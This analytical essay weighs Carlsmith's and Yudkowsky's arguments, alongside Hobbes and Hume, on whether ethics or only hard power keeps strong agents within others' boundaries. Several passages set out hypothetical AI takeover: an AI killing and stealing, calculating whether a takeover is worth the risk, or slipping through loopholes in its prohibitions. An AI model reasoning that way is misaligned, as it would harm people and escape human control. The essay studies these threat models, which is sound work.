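# Can human liberal ethics restrain powerful agents?

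## What makes a boundary bind

Nearly every moral and legal tradition treats certain things as belonging to someone, such as a person's body, a house, a family's savings or a country's territory, and forbids others to enter, use or destroy them without permission. Philosophers have long asked what makes such limits binding, and writers on artificial intelligence now ask what would make them binding on machines that may become much stronger than the people around them. The question is hardest where strength is unequal. Neighbours of equal strength have practical reasons to respect the fence between them, whatever they think of its moral standing. A neighbour who could seize the other's garden at no risk lacks those reasons, so if he stays on his own side, something else must be keeping him there.

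In *Being nicer than Clippy*, a January 2024 essay in a series on how humans should relate to AI systems whose values differ from theirs, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what makes a boundary bind. He was examining the view of AI risk held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for warning that powerful AI systems would by default kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's view, only hard power and ethics make a boundary bind, and the feared AI has all of the hard power and none of the ethics, so no boundary restrains it. Carlsmith did not say whether Yudkowsky was right that there are only these two, but he did claim that "humans often have the ethics bit".

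He immediately narrowed the claim to human liberals as they currently understand themselves. This is a real concession, since people's understanding of themselves is weak evidence of what they would do with far more power. In a footnote, he also conceded that human societies today often back their walls with adequate hard power, and he hoped they would continue to. This makes it hard to observe the effect of the ethics alone. A front door is protected by a moral rule, a lock and a police force, so when a passer-by doesn't enter, we can't tell which of them kept him out.

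### The terms

Hard power is the ability to stop or punish someone who crosses a boundary, through force, law or economic loss. Examples include a lock, a prison sentence and a customer's threat to take her business elsewhere. Ethical restraint is choosing not to cross a boundary because doing so would be wrong, when one would gain from crossing it and go unpunished. A shopper shows ethical restraint when she hands back excess change that the cashier would never have missed.

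An agent's domain is what the agent is properly entitled to control, such as its body, property, territory or private life. The agent may be a person, a state or an AI system. The boundary is the limit of the domain, which others may not cross without the agent's consent. A teenager's diary is part of her domain, so her brother crosses a boundary if he reads it in secret. Theft, murder and invasion are boundary-crossings on a larger scale.

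People often dispute where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and how taxing the rich to help the poor fits with respect for what people own. A boundary also doesn't protect everything inside it. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and many people think that grave abuses inside a country can justify intervention from outside. Carlsmith observes that crossing a boundary in such cases is often justified because it prevents the violation of another boundary inside it, as in child abuse or genocide. So a crossing is not always a failure of ethics. The cases that test ethical restraint are those in which a strong party could cross for its own benefit, or merely to impose its own tastes.

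Liberal ethics, in the sense used in political philosophy, is the moral tradition that gives each agent a protected domain and tolerates what others do in theirs. A man who thinks his neighbour wastes every evening on bad television, but leaves him to it, is acting as a liberal. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do within their own space "meddling preferences". A liberal may have many of them, but he does not enforce them even when he becomes strong enough to get away with it.

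An optimiser is an agent that searches for the actions that best achieve its goal. A car's route planner, for example, compares possible routes and picks the quickest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to search internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't meet this definition because its designer did the searching.

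The best-known optimiser in discussions of AI risk is an imaginary machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with the idea's first appearance, on a mailing list, and explains that paperclips suited the example because they carry so little emotional charge. The machine bears nobody malice, but its goal gives it a use for all the matter and energy within reach, including the matter that people are made of. This machine is the "Clippy" in Carlsmith's title.

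Many readers took the story as a warning about designers who give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said, according to the Alignment Forum entry, that he meant an AI whose designers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. The difference hardly matters for boundaries, because in both cases the optimiser compares plans by how well they serve its goal, including plans that intrude on someone else's house or body. Such a plan can rank lower for two reasons: someone is likely to stop or punish the optimiser, or something in the optimiser's own values counts against the crossing. These reasons correspond to Carlsmith's pair, hard power and ethics, which follows from how the optimiser searches. A more powerful optimiser can rearrange more of the world, so it has more such plans to choose from.

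### When an agent crosses

Economists who study crime can compare the law and morality as incentives. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this account, offenders can have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs. Steven Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, treated morality as a further source of incentives, which works through guilt and disapproval as well as virtuous feelings and praise.

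Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, combine the two in a single inequality. Their example is littering in a park. Where no law forbids it, a person litters only if the benefit to him exceeds the guilt he will feel. Where a law does forbid it, the benefit must exceed that guilt, plus any extra guilt at breaking a law, plus the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. In a slightly simpler notation, an agent crosses a boundary when

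G > pL + m

Here G is the gain from crossing, p the chance of punishment, L the loss that punishment would bring, and m the weight of the agent's own moral objection, measured in the same units as the gain. Hard power that punishes acts through pL, and ethics acts through m. Hard power that blocks a crossing outright, such as a good lock, reduces G instead, because an attempt that will probably fail is worth less. Carlsmith reasons similarly about AI systems. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that, in a world where power is fairly widely spread, an AI's decision whether to attempt a takeover would depend on the upside, the probability of success and how good its alternative was.

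Suppose an agent would gain 100 by crossing a boundary and lose 500 if punished, and its moral objection weighs 40. If the chance of punishment is 0.3, the expected punishment plus the moral objection is 150 + 40 = 190, which exceeds the gain, so the agent holds back. If the chance falls to 0.05, the total drops to 25 + 40 = 65 and the agent crosses, even though its ethics have not changed. The switch comes when the chance of punishment is 0.12, where the total equals the gain.

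It helps to set beside this agent another with the same opportunities and no moral objection whatever.

| Chance of punishment | Expected punishment (pL) | Agent with m = 40 | Agent with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 150 | holds back (190 against 100) | holds back (150 against 100) |
| 0.15 | 75 | holds back (115 against 100) | crosses (75 against 100) |
| 0.05 | 25 | crosses (65 against 100) | crosses (25 against 100) |

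At a 0.30 chance of punishment, the scrupulous and unscrupulous agents both hold back, so observed restraint does not by itself show ethical restraint. Crossing the boundary does not show that an agent has no ethics either, since both agents cross at 0.05. The moral objection changes what an agent does only when the chance of punishment is in a middle range, here between 0.12 and 0.20. For ethics to restrain an agent with no help from hard power (p = 0), the objection would have to weigh at least as much as the whole gain, which is 100 in this case.

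Real cases are less clear, because nobody can infer m from an agent's behaviour. Ayres and colleagues mention reports that roughly half of New York City's bus riders do not pay the fare. We can't tell from that figure whether the other half pay because they think it wrong to ride free or because they fear an inspector, perhaps more than they need to.

The same work also distinguishes guilt from shame, which look alike from outside. Guilt needs no audience, but shame depends on other people's disapproval. Shame therefore works much like a punishment. It weakens as the chance of exposure falls, so it belongs with pL. A ruler who spares a minority only because he fears disgrace abroad may stop once he can hide what he does to it.

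People can also feel guilty about breaking the law as such. Ayres and colleagues work through a case in which littering is worth 3 to a person, breaking any law causes him 1 unit of guilt, and nobody enforces the ban on littering. If littering itself causes him less than 2 units of guilt, he litters with or without the law. Between 2 and 3, the law stops him. Above 3, he wouldn't litter even if it were legal. This is encouraging, because it means law can restrain people without police. But an agent powerful enough to write the law can repeal it, and would then lose the part of its objection that came from the law.

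The inequality treats wrongness as something a large enough benefit can outweigh, a limitation many moral philosophers would object to. Someone who regards the ban on killing as a side constraint, a limit on what one may do rather than a consideration to weigh against others, would say that m has no finite value. The rule can represent such a person, who never crosses the boundary however large the benefit, but it gives no reason to think that such people exist or would stay that way.

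### Four ways to test restraint

Restraint is robust if it persists when the agent's circumstances or values change, and contingent otherwise. The inequality suggests which factors to try to change.

The most obvious change is a wider power gap, the difference between two agents' ability to impose their will. As the gap widens, p and L fall because the weaker party can punish the stronger one only a little, or not at all. Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to kill off other agents or block any attempt to interfere with it. Against such an agent, pL is close to zero, so any remaining protection must come from m.

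A larger G, the gain an agent gives up by holding back, also tests restraint. The agent in the example refuses 100 when the chance of punishment is 0.3, but it would take 200 at the same risk. Power tends to increase G as well as lower the risk, since an agent that can do more with land, energy or labour gains more by seizing them.

Moral distance is how far the weaker party is from those the stronger party regards as its equals. A person who would never take a friend's wallet may object much less to cheating an insurance company. Greater distance lowers m, the moral objection, because the victim counts for less in the agent's eyes. In the table's middle row, lowering m from 40 to 10 reduces the right-hand side from 115 to 85, and the agent crosses the boundary even though neither party has become stronger and the prize is no bigger.

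An agent's values may also change through reflection, a new creed, the experience of power or, in an AI system, further training. Bostrom argued that an agent with a single top goal would not rationally exchange it for another, because doing so would make the current goal less likely to be achieved. He added that this need not apply to humans, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal. If he is right, humans lack a safeguard against changing values that a well-designed AI might have. Even a person who now shows restraint despite great power, high stakes and distant victims might later reason his way out of it or gradually lose it.

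People disagree about which changes restraint would survive. Carlsmith thinks that human liberals already have an ethic that restrains them towards agents with different values, and that it should guide how the strong treat the weak. A more sceptical view is that such restraint is an arrangement between parties of roughly equal strength, and lapses once one of them has nothing to fear or gain from the other. Yudkowsky grants that people can be nice in this way, but he thinks their niceness is a contingent product of human, or at least evolved, history, and that AIs will not have it by default. Some who are more hopeful about AI reply that even slight kindness would be enough, since a very powerful agent could spare the weak while giving up very little. Their critics doubt that such slight concern would take a form the weak could live with. Others expect respect for boundaries to appear in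 many kinds of agent, because it helps agents with different aims live side by side. Absolutists about moral constraints think a true constraint holds however much is at stake, while threshold deontologists think it may give way once the stakes are high enough. Carlsmith notes that the stakes can soon pass that threshold for an agent that can remake the world.

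## The case that liberal ethics already restrains the strong

Carlsmith begins his defence of human ethics with total utilitarianism, a respectable moral theory that has the same problem as the paperclip machine. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would want to turn all available matter into hedonium, a hypothetical substance that yields as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies yield less pleasure than hedonium made from the same atoms would, so the utilitarian has a reason to take them apart. The same problem arises if the agent values beauty or fun instead of pleasure. An agent that cares only about how matter is arranged will hardly ever find living creatures already arranged the way it wants.

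He argues that human values also cover how to treat those who want something else. He calls this part of them niceness, meaning that another agent's preferences carry some weight of their own. If a race of aliens doesn't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life. He doesn't claim that only preferences count, because an agent who served everyone's preferences alike would have to serve the sadist's too. He defends a more modest standard of not killing or enslaving others, treating them with respect, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. He would like humans to be creatures that aliens would not dread creating.

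### Two worries about AI

People who fear AI systems with the wrong values usually fear two things. The first is that the systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The second is that the systems will gain enough influence to steer the future by their own values instead of human ones, leaving it with almost nothing worth having. Carlsmith separates these fears because liberal norms cover killing and stealing much more fully than they cover steering the future. The two are easy to treat as one because an AI with the right values would do neither of these things.

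An AI that kills and steals is an aggressor, and liberal societies both forbid aggression and allow unusual force against it. *Being nicer than Clippy* illustrates this with two cases. If five people break into your house to murder you, you may kill all five if you have no other way to survive. But you may not drive over five people in the road, even if you are dying and have no other way to reach the hospital. The cases differ because the people in the road have attacked nobody. Carlsmith adds that the AI case is more awkward because humans are creating the possible aggressor, without adequate care and for motives that are not always admirable.

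To examine the steering worry by itself, he imagines a society like ours with one extra group, the humans-who-like-paperclips. This sect appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they mostly want to spend their own money making paperclips. They fill their gardens and garages with neat stacks of boxes, and the richer members own warehouses. Their neighbours include a woman who listens to noise music, a stamp collector and a Mormon. A liberal asks whether the sect breaks any laws or hurts anyone, and if it doesn't, she leaves it alone. She considers its members' different values no more of a problem than the stamp collector's.

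Carlsmith then supposes that the sect prospers. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than other people, and they make everyone else richer and healthier. They acquire more and more capital and political influence, always through honest, consensual deals. Analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith also stipulates that they will still respect the law and other people's boundaries at that point. Everyone else keeps a secure domain that is very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

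He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, since some twenty billion galaxies may be within reach, by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. But the sect has not robbed anyone. He compares the contest for the galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land, rather than one invading the other. He admits that the comparison recalls colonialism and insists that the land must really be empty. People who dislike paperclips may compete for the galaxies as hard as they like within the rules, but they may not treat the sect as an invader. If they attacked it to get a better future, they would be the aggressors.

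This argument depends heavily on the supposition that the sect stays restrained. Carlsmith says it is natural to wonder whether such good behaviour would last once the sect was dominant, but he stipulates that it would. His story therefore explains how liberals should judge a dominant group that stays restrained, but gives no evidence that a dominant group would do so.

The majority in the story also has a reason to break liberal norms. While the sect is small, the majority could easily confiscate its warehouses, and once the forecasts come in, the majority knows it will lose most of the galaxies if it leaves the sect alone. In the inequality G > pL + m, the gain G has become enormous and the expected punishment pL is still close to zero. Liberal norms still forbid the confiscation, but a real majority's moral objection m might not be large enough to prevent it.

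### Why a ranking of worlds respects no boundary

A liberal does not enforce her meddling preferences, which are her preferences about how other people live. Such preferences become dangerous in an agent that acts on an axiology, a ranking of whole worlds from worse to better. Because an axiology ranks whole worlds, it covers even what people do in their own homes.

Jim, one of Carlsmith's characters, spends his evenings drunk in front of bad television. Suppose this gives him 3 units of wellbeing a night, while Mozart would give him 5, minus 1 for his annoyance at being made to listen. Forcing Mozart on him then improves the world by 1 unit, minus any wellbeing lost in doing the forcing. If breaking in and supervising him would use up 4 units, an agent guided by total wellbeing leaves him alone. If a new device reduces that to a tenth of a unit, the agent breaks in. The calculation gives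 no weight to the fact that the home is Jim's. He is protected only while interference is difficult, so he is least safe from the strongest agents.

A liberal can accept the same ranking and still behave differently. The agent in the example considers everything it can do and picks whatever leads to the best world. The liberal first rules out actions that cross a boundary, then compares the rest. She may still recommend Mozart to Jim or buy him a ticket. When she becomes more powerful, she can do more, but she still rules out breaking into Jim's house.

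One could try to build respect for boundaries into the ranking of worlds, so that worlds with fewer boundary crossings count as better. Carlsmith says such rankings are rare in practice. Under such a ranking, an agent should also cross one boundary whenever that would prevent two other crossings of the same kind, which is not how most people think about murder.

The blog No Set Gauge, which builds on Carlsmith's contrast, finds an irony in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky believes deeply in liberalism, but his theory of rationality leads him to expect that any sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue a single vision for all the matter in the universe.

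### Waking up among aliens

Yudkowsky makes an exception for nice people. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer owned by extremely slow-moving aliens. In this scenario, Fridman can overpower the aliens and wants their society to be very different from the one they want. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter the aliens on his way out, and Fridman eventually agreed.

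This is weak evidence of restraint, since it is only a guest's prediction that his host would behave well in an imaginary situation. It is more useful as a point of agreement, because even Yudkowsky does not think that every mind would kill everyone once it could. So he and Carlsmith disagree about where niceness comes from and how far one can rely on it.

The agreement is also limited to killing. Yudkowsky pressed Fridman to take over the alien world as well, suggesting with a grin that he think of it as "world optimization" rather than domination. He argued that Fridman could end the suffering caused by the aliens' wars or something like factory farming. Carlsmith removes the suffering from the case. He thinks that if Fridman woke among peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips, Fridman should mostly leave them alone and perhaps move to another planet, however much he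 preferred fun to paperclips.

In 2004, Yudkowsky recommended restraint to an imagined team of programmers whose AI could impose their own values on the whole future. He urged them to have it carry out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, so far as those wishes agreed. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. His reasons included fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would favor counting the wishes of any AI systems that shared the world by then and had moral standing. If we could exclude them because their values differ from ours, the programmers could exclude most of humanity on the same ground. None of this shows that powerful agents would follow such advice.

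### Exceptions for preventing harm

In the alien computer example, Yudkowsky appealed to suffering because liberals allow some boundaries to be crossed to prevent harms such as child abuse or genocide. If a strong agent could justify nearly any intervention as preventing such harms, liberal ethics would constrain it very little.

Yudkowsky's own novella *Three Worlds Collide*, which he published online in 2009 to illustrate some points about the nature of morality, is a good test of this. In its opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a species whose members each have about a hundred children and eat all but about one of them. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The adults love their children but regard the eating as a holy sacrifice, and their word for "good" literally means eating children. They have had the technology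 to limit themselves to a single birth and chose not to use it. Their ship is also much weaker than the human one, and the human pilot thinks he could break any shield it put up.

The humans decide to intervene by force. Carlsmith accepts that harm on this scale can justify crossing a boundary, and notes that the humans look for a way to save the children while preserving what they can of the aliens' culture. This exception permits the humans to rescue victims who are begging for help, but gives them no claim on the aliens' planets or art.

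Then a much stronger species, the Superhappies, arrives. They regard human pain much as the humans regard the eating of children, and they propose to remove pain from human nature. Readers debating the story under its fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, saw that the Superhappies had a liberal-sounding argument, because human children feel pain without ever having agreed to it. Some of the Babyeaters' science fiction features monsters who do not eat their children and whom decent people must exterminate.

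The liberal exception clearly does not cover the Babyeaters' fantasy, because no human child complains of not being eaten. It is less effective against the Superhappies, because a child with a broken arm does object to the pain, and her parents have decided for her that a life with pain in it is better. One reader suggested that the Superhappies might switch pain off by default and let anyone who wanted it switch it back on. This would answer the complaint about children and leave adults free to choose. The liberal limits on intervention still restrain the Superhappies by favouring the smallest change that helps the victim, but they do not prevent them from intervening.

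The rule still constrains the strong, because the exception doesn't justify seizing a peaceful neighbour's paperclips, forcing Mozart on Jim, or taking a weaker people's land because one would use it better. But an agent with a broad enough idea of "harm" can find victims almost anywhere, and a strong one needs nobody else to agree. Liberals have also put whole peoples outside the rule, as John Stuart Mill did when he exempted "barbarians". In a comment on *The Super Happy People*, another part of the story, one reader opposed war on the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humans, and he asked how he would want it to treat humans.

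Yudkowsky wrote a "Normal Ending", in which the Superhappies alter humanity, and a "True Ending", in which the crew prevents it. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that one of the most common reactions is to think the "Normal" ending better. People who discuss online fiction are not a representative sample of humanity, but some of them evidently follow the argument from harm even when it counts against their own species.

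Technology may widen the exception further. Carlsmith expects that people will one day be able to create suffering digital minds on a personal computer, and he thinks people have no more right to abuse such minds at home than to abuse children there. Enforcing that rule could mean inspecting what everyone does on their own computers, which would be a large intrusion into private life.

### Niceness as a source of strength

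Some writers think liberal societies have survived for a more practical reason than conscience. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, imagines liberal niceness as a god named Elua, "the god of flowers and free love", who is also terrifying. Elua's enemies keep having unfortunate accidents, and Alexander says no one knows exactly how.

Carlsmith offers some less mysterious explanations. People prefer to live and work in free and tolerant societies, and many European scientists, Germans among them, ended up working on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. Secure boundaries also save resources that would otherwise be spent on conflict. If these explanations are complete, the tolerance comes more from prudence than from ethics, and it may end when it is no longer useful.

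A stronger version of the argument concerns character. Carlsmith mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him, and a driver will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in the city, he gains nothing by paying. But if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, and the driver can tell, she leaves him in the desert. People who keep their word even when they could get away with cheating can therefore do better than people who calculate what they would gain each time. Their restraint is sincere, and it also benefits them, at least on average. But this advantage depends on the driver's judgement, and a good enough liar would get the lift without paying.

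Carlsmith is cautiously sympathetic to Alexander's larger claim. Yudkowsky's followers tend to hold that an agent's values don't affect how powerful it can become, so niceness gives it no more advantage than a taste for paperclips. Carlsmith replies that some goals may be easier to achieve than others. Humans came to value niceness partly because it succeeded under certain conditions, so he would not be surprised if it were still useful. He concedes that many of its practical benefits arise among agents with roughly equal power. But he thinks it is too early to dismiss those benefits in the case of AI, because humans and AI systems may be fairly evenly matched for some crucial period.

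### What the ethic leaves unsettled

Carlsmith claims only that humans have some ethic of this kind. He denies that it is settled or that its structure is so natural that many other kinds of agent would arrive at it. He also does not present it as neutral, because deciding which differences to tolerate requires particular human values.

Carlsmith also doubts that liberalism is enough for a good future. Everyone could obey the law and honour property rights while all the conscious beings gradually die, lose what they own or fail to compete, until love, joy and consciousness are gone. No Set Gauge adds that such a world may not even stay liberal. If some behaviour is better at gaining power, free competition rewards it until the people who behave that way are strong enough to violate other people's boundaries. A government can prevent this by force, but then everyone who wants power will try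 to capture the government. Carlsmith agrees that liberalism needs hard power against those who refuse its terms.

One commenter on *Being nicer than Clippy* raised the more basic objection that nobody can say which boundaries count. Parents decide what their children eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often against the children's will. Everyone agrees that sexual abuse is different, but the commenter argued that people tell these cases apart by the harm done, not by any boundary, and that societies settle what counts as harm through ugly political fights. He also pointed to homeowners who block new housing because it would take their sunlight, treating a real but minor intrusion as grounds for a veto. Another commenter replied that liberalism has always had such problems but is still the best way anyone has found to handle conflicts of value short of war.

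That reply is fair but limited, and the objection is also weaker than it seems. Someone who can't say whether a tall building wrongs the neighbours it shades still knows that burning down their houses would wrong them. The acts people fear most from a powerful AI, such as killing everyone and taking what they own, are clear violations too.

Vague boundaries do give a clever agent room to exploit them. Yudkowsky expects that an AI given a list of prohibitions would look for the nearest plan the list doesn't forbid. If the rule bans entering Jim's house, the AI might buy up the street and cut off his electricity. Niceness in Carlsmith's sense offers some protection, because an agent that gives weight to what Jim wants has a reason not to drive him out, even by means no rule mentions. Niceness helps less when the neighbours want incompatible things, as with the sunlight and the new flats. Someone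 must then decide whose claim prevails, and if one party is far stronger than the rest, that party may be judging its own case.

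## The case that restraint holds only between rough equals

On an older account, people respect boundaries because they fear one another. If that account is right, Carlsmith's human liberals learned their habits among people who could retaliate, and we can infer little from those habits about how they would treat people who couldn't.

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) starts from the premise that people differ little in strength. Some are visibly stronger than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in judgement. He argues, partly as a joke, that wisdom must be equally distributed because everyone is content with his own share, and there is no better sign of equal distribution than that.

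Hobbes argues that equality alone does not produce peace. Two equals who want the same field can each hope to get it, and whoever plants it must expect others to come in force to take the crop and perhaps his life. Since nobody can be sure of his neighbours, the most reasonable way to stay safe is to strike first and master as many people as possible. Even those content with a modest holding have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake and a man who only defends himself will not last long. The fighting stops once everyone fears a common power. Until then, nothing is unjust, and a man owns whatever he can get for as long as he can keep it.

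Equality does give people a motive to want that common power. People who can all kill one another have good reason to fear death and seek terms of peace. Someone whom nobody could harm would lack this reason, as Hobbes accepts in the second part of *Leviathan*. He argues that everyone naturally had a right to everything, including to rule everyone else, and that people gave it up because none of them could enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up. Hobbes applies this to God, whose right to afflict people he derives from God's omnipotence and not from his having created them. He reads the Book of Job the same way, since God answers an innocent man's complaint there by pointing to his own power.

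A small example shows how much depends on the ability to do damage. Suppose two parties dispute land worth 100 and care only about the land. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the fighting hasn't destroyed, so neither will accept a deal worth less than it expects to get by fighting.

| Stronger party's chance of winning | Value the fight would destroy | What the stronger party expects from fighting | What the weaker party can get in a deal |
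|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 72 | 8 to 28 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 80 | 0 to 20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the third row, the weaker party is certain to lose, but it may still keep something because its resistance would spoil part of the land. In the last row, it can't spoil any of the land, so a stronger party that cares only about the land has no reason to leave it anything.

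Hobbes also offers evidence from daily life, though it is weaker than it sounds. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors, and locks his chests against his own servants and children, even though laws and public officers protect him. Hobbes asks whether this man does not accuse mankind by his actions as much as Hobbes does by his words. But a householder buys a lock because of the one visitor in a thousand who would steal, so we can infer little from the lock about the other visitors.

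### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume (1751), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, reached a similar conclusion without Hobbes's low opinion of human nature. By justice he mainly means the rules of property and promising, and he argues that these rules bind people only because they are useful. He tests this by imagining cases where the rules would be useless, and concludes that in those cases they no longer oblige anyone. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody now owns the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about himself, people would need no fences or contracts, and close families already come near to this. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them without asking whose it was. A decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can reach.

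Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and they could hold no property against us. They would have to hand over anything we wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did. He would not call this a society, because a society requires some degree of equality. He adds that humans plainly stand in this position towards animals.

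A farmer who follows Hume's laws of humanity feeds his hens well and doesn't torment them, but he still takes their eggs and moves them when he wants the field for something else. Those laws limit how roughly he may treat the hens, but they give the hens no domain of their own. Under liberal ethics, Jim, with his drink and bad television, has much more protection, because his house remains his however gently someone would carry him out of it. Hume therefore grants the powerless some of what Carlsmith calls niceness, but no boundaries.

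Strictly, this claim is about what the strong would owe such creatures, and people can behave better or worse than they owe. In Hume's own example, Europeans behaved worse. Their superiority over the "barbarous Indians", he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

Hume never doubts that the Europeans were superior, but his word "imagine" suggests that they exaggerated the gap. People who can fight back and make their resentment felt pass Hume's test, so justice should have applied to them. But the Europeans judged for themselves whether the other side was strong enough to deserve justice, and they stood to gain by deciding that it wasn't. Hume also hoped that kindness would take over where justice ended, yet by his own account the Europeans abandoned humanity as well as justice.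 That counts against his hope, though one sentence in a work of philosophy is thin evidence about the conquest of a continent.

Elsewhere in the same section, Hume is more hopeful. Rules of justice begin within a family, spread to a society of several families, and spread again when separate societies find it convenient to deal with each other. He thinks history shows this gradual expansion. But this growth depends on usefulness, so by the same reasoning justice could shrink if one society stopped needing the others.

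### People who did not make the rules

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, observed that Hume added the condition of equality late. His earlier *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as the conditions in which justice arises. Baier thinks the case of women led him to add the third. The *Treatise* had described special duties of chastity that convention imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women could have been parties to a convention that bound them so much more tightly than men. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that men acting together have enough bodily force in every country to keep women in a kind of slavery, but that women commonly escape it through social skill and charm. Charm is a kind of power, but it fits awkwardly into a theory about the ability to make resentment felt.

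Baier objects that Hume seems to assume that rules will not protect people who take no part in making them. Children make no laws but can have rights under the laws adults agree on. She therefore reads Hume charitably, as saying only that powerless creatures could not depend on the rules to protect them, which allows that the rules might.

Hume's claim that property rules between us and the powerless creatures would be useless also depends on whose interests he counts. His reason is that no inconvenience ever follows when we take what they have, but he means no inconvenience to us. The creatures would find secure property extremely useful. Hume says elsewhere that the rules of justice exist for the good of mankind, so his argument works only if he leaves out everyone who cannot retaliate, who would otherwise have as good a claim to property as anyone. But then he has described a truce among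 the strong, and it is hard to see why anybody should admire that as a virtue.

These replies are effective against Hume's account of what people owe, but they do less to show that the strong will meet those obligations. A child has enforceable rights largely because adults watch each other. A father who beats his son may have to answer to neighbours, a court and the police, all of them much stronger than the boy. Children also grow up, and a parent may one day depend on a son he has mistreated. Permanently weak creatures facing a single master would have neither protection. But the case of children does show that the weak can be protected without any strength of their own if someone strong is willing to act for them.

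### Spreading power instead of improving values

Some writers on AI conclude that people should think less about what powerful agents will want and more about who could stop them. The economist Robin Hanson complains that people who worry about AI risk seek too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith, who discusses Hanson's criticisms in an earlier essay of the series, finds parts of this one implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

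Rudolf Laine, who writes No Set Gauge, suspects that the emphasis on values sometimes suits AI companies. A company that expects to win the race to build powerful AI would much rather have the public argue about what the machine should maximise than about how to constrain the company. He accepts that most people who talk about AI values are sincere, but he thinks that if enormous power is coming anyway, the scarce thing will be the means of enforcing boundaries against it.

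Laine takes his evidence from the history of weapons, relying on *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was rare, so a small military elite armed with it could rule everyone else. Iron weapons were cheap enough to make in bulk, and rulers then needed many ordinary people to fight for them. Armoured knights concentrated power again until mass-produced firearms spread it out. Most of the institutions of modern democracy date from the era of firearms and mass armies, when states also increasingly depended on a rich and skilled population. This pattern is suggestive, but many other things changed in the same centuries, including the spread of literacy, social mobility and trade, which Laine mentions.

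He wants engineers to build technologies that preserve this balance. His best example is encryption, because encrypting a message takes almost no time, while cracking it could take a supercomputer hundreds of years. He also wants faster vaccines against engineered diseases, and solar panels and batteries that make households harder to coerce. He admits that the same self-sufficiency that protects a household from blackmail would give a ruler less reason to treat other people well.

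A commenter under Laine's essay agreed that decentralisation keeps the world nice, but thought that only the spread of military potential matters, especially offensive potential. The commenter argued that being economically useful does not protect people, since a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. On this account, democracy arose because a peasant can quickly learn to shoot a knight. The commenter was unimpressed by encryption, because a stronger party can beat the secret out of its owner, and because a code that hides a dissident's letters would also hide the torture of simulated minds. A later comment in the thread argued more exactly that, since the strong can always hurt the weak somehow, what matters is whether the weak can hurt them back. This applies Hume's test of resentment to military power. The first commenter expected AI weapons to favour the bigger side overwhelmingly,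 and could foresee only tyranny.

Another reader replied that arming everyone leads to civil war, citing Somalia and Afghanistan. Hobbes would have agreed, since he wanted people to escape a world in which anyone can kill anyone. The same reader thought that skilled workers restrain a state better than armed peasants do. His example was Andrei Sakharov, who helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights. Forcing a physicist to have ideas is much harder than forcing a slave to dig, so the diamond mine example does not fully refute the argument that economic dependence restrains the powerful. This protection would disappear if machines could do the physicist's work.

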